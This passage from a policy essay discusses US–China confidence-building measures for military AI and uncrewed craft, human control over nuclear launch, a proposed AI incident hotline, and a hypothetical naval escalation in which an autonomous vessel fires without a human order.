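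CNAS recommends that the United States start with a declaration of its own, alongside allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It should then negotiate small additions to its existing agreements with China, and later seek a fuller set of measures:

- radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can communicate with uncrewed ones;
- no blinding of uncrewed craft's navigation sensors and no interference with their control links;
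- uncrewed aircraft that fly in a way that minimises the hazard to others;
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea craft;
- a right for either side to exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear rule, at any time and for as long as it needs.

The right of exemption makes the other measures easier to accept, but it also lets states suspend them in a crisis, when they would be needed most. Using it could itself be dangerous, because if the delegating state announced that its vessels would no longer follow the rules, the approving state might reasonably expect an imminent attack.

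### Limits on nuclear launch and major operations

Two states can disagree about how much autonomy to give patrol vessels and still agree that no machine should launch a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide any way to verify it. It also left open how far software may shape the warnings leaders use to decide whether to launch.

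A rival would probably not notice if a state broke a promise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre argue that this does little harm, because most governments would sign only if they already intended to keep humans in charge for reasons that don't depend on what others do. However, a state that fears a sudden attack on its leaders may be quicker to launch on an ambiguous warning if it gives up automatic retaliation. CNAS's proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft is also hard to reconcile with Shugart's own advice, because he lists the presence of a nuclear weapon among the things that rivals cannot readily verify.

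The United States has also promoted a broader political declaration on military AI, introduced at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration, which is not binding, asks states to test their systems properly, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reports that more than 150 representatives of over 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to carry it out. China and Russia did not endorse it. The declaration may improve practice among America's partners, but it cannot settle much between rivals unless both endorse it.

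The newest promise is also the vaguest. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's official account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi told Trump AI should always remain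 under human control.

The agreement's effect depends almost entirely on what "major" means. If the word covers only the decision to start a war or a large operation, the delegating state already complies, because people decided to put its fleet on alert and a single vessel firing on a corvette is not a major operation. If the agreement covers every military decision, as other parts of Bessent's remarks suggest, it comes close to the human-approval rule and would conflict with published American policy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

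### A channel that somebody has to answer

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets a government explain an accident before its rival decides how to respond. It only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

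CNAS suggests that Beijing regards military links as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington values them most when relations are worst. War on the Rocks adds that Chinese officials may want American commanders to feel at risk so that they stay away from China's coast. If that is right, a working hotline would partly undermine that aim, and better equipment would not make Chinese officials more willing to answer calls.

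On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom noted that the announcement did not set a starting date, define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share.

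The channel may not be meant for weapons. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed AI agents that break into computer systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, though one said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The first step is easier for an armed vessel because the government owns it, but agreeing on a threshold is just as hard.

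On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that the details of the channel had not yet been settled. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

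### One warning in the strait

A simple warning could have stopped the seventy-minute escalation in the strait partway through. The delegating state could promise to announce immediately any attack that no person specifically ordered. A promise covering only vessels that are out of control would not have applied, because the vessel that hit the corvette did what its settings allowed.

The corvette is hit at 14:00, as before, and 12 sailors die. The delegating state's headquarters learns of the attack at 14:10. At 14:12 its duty officer broadcasts on the open distress frequency that nobody ordered the shot, that other vessels may still fire on warships inside the zone, and that rescuers should send unarmed boats. The approving state is jamming the vessels' control links but not the distress frequency, so the frigate's captain hears the message. At 14:25 he stops outside the line and sends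 boats for the survivors.

The warning stops the fourth step, the attack on the frigate, so five more sailors survive and the approving state's ministers have one attack to judge at 15:10 instead of two. The officer can also ask the approving state to stop jamming so that an order to hold fire gets through. Only the delegating state needs to make the promise, but the other side has to listen. If the delegating state breaks the promise by staying silent, the ministers will notice as soon as they learn that nobody ordered the first shot.

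Headquarters has 15 minutes before the frigate crosses the line, and at 14:10 nobody there can yet explain what happened. An officer who waits for an explanation, or for a minister's permission, will probably speak too late. The message therefore has to be drafted in advance, and the duty officer needs the authority to send it.

The approving state's ministers must also decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, they put the chance that the delegating government ordered the attack at 0.3. If such a warning has a probability of 0.7 after an unordered attack and only 0.1 after an ordered one, it lowers their estimate to about 0.06. The lower estimate is reasonable if an attacker would have wanted to sink the frigate too. But if the attacker's aim was to seize the islet, a warning that kept warships out of the zone would serve that aim. The warning would then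 be as likely after an ordered attack as after an unordered one, and the estimate should stay at 0.3 until the ministers know whether landing craft are on their way.
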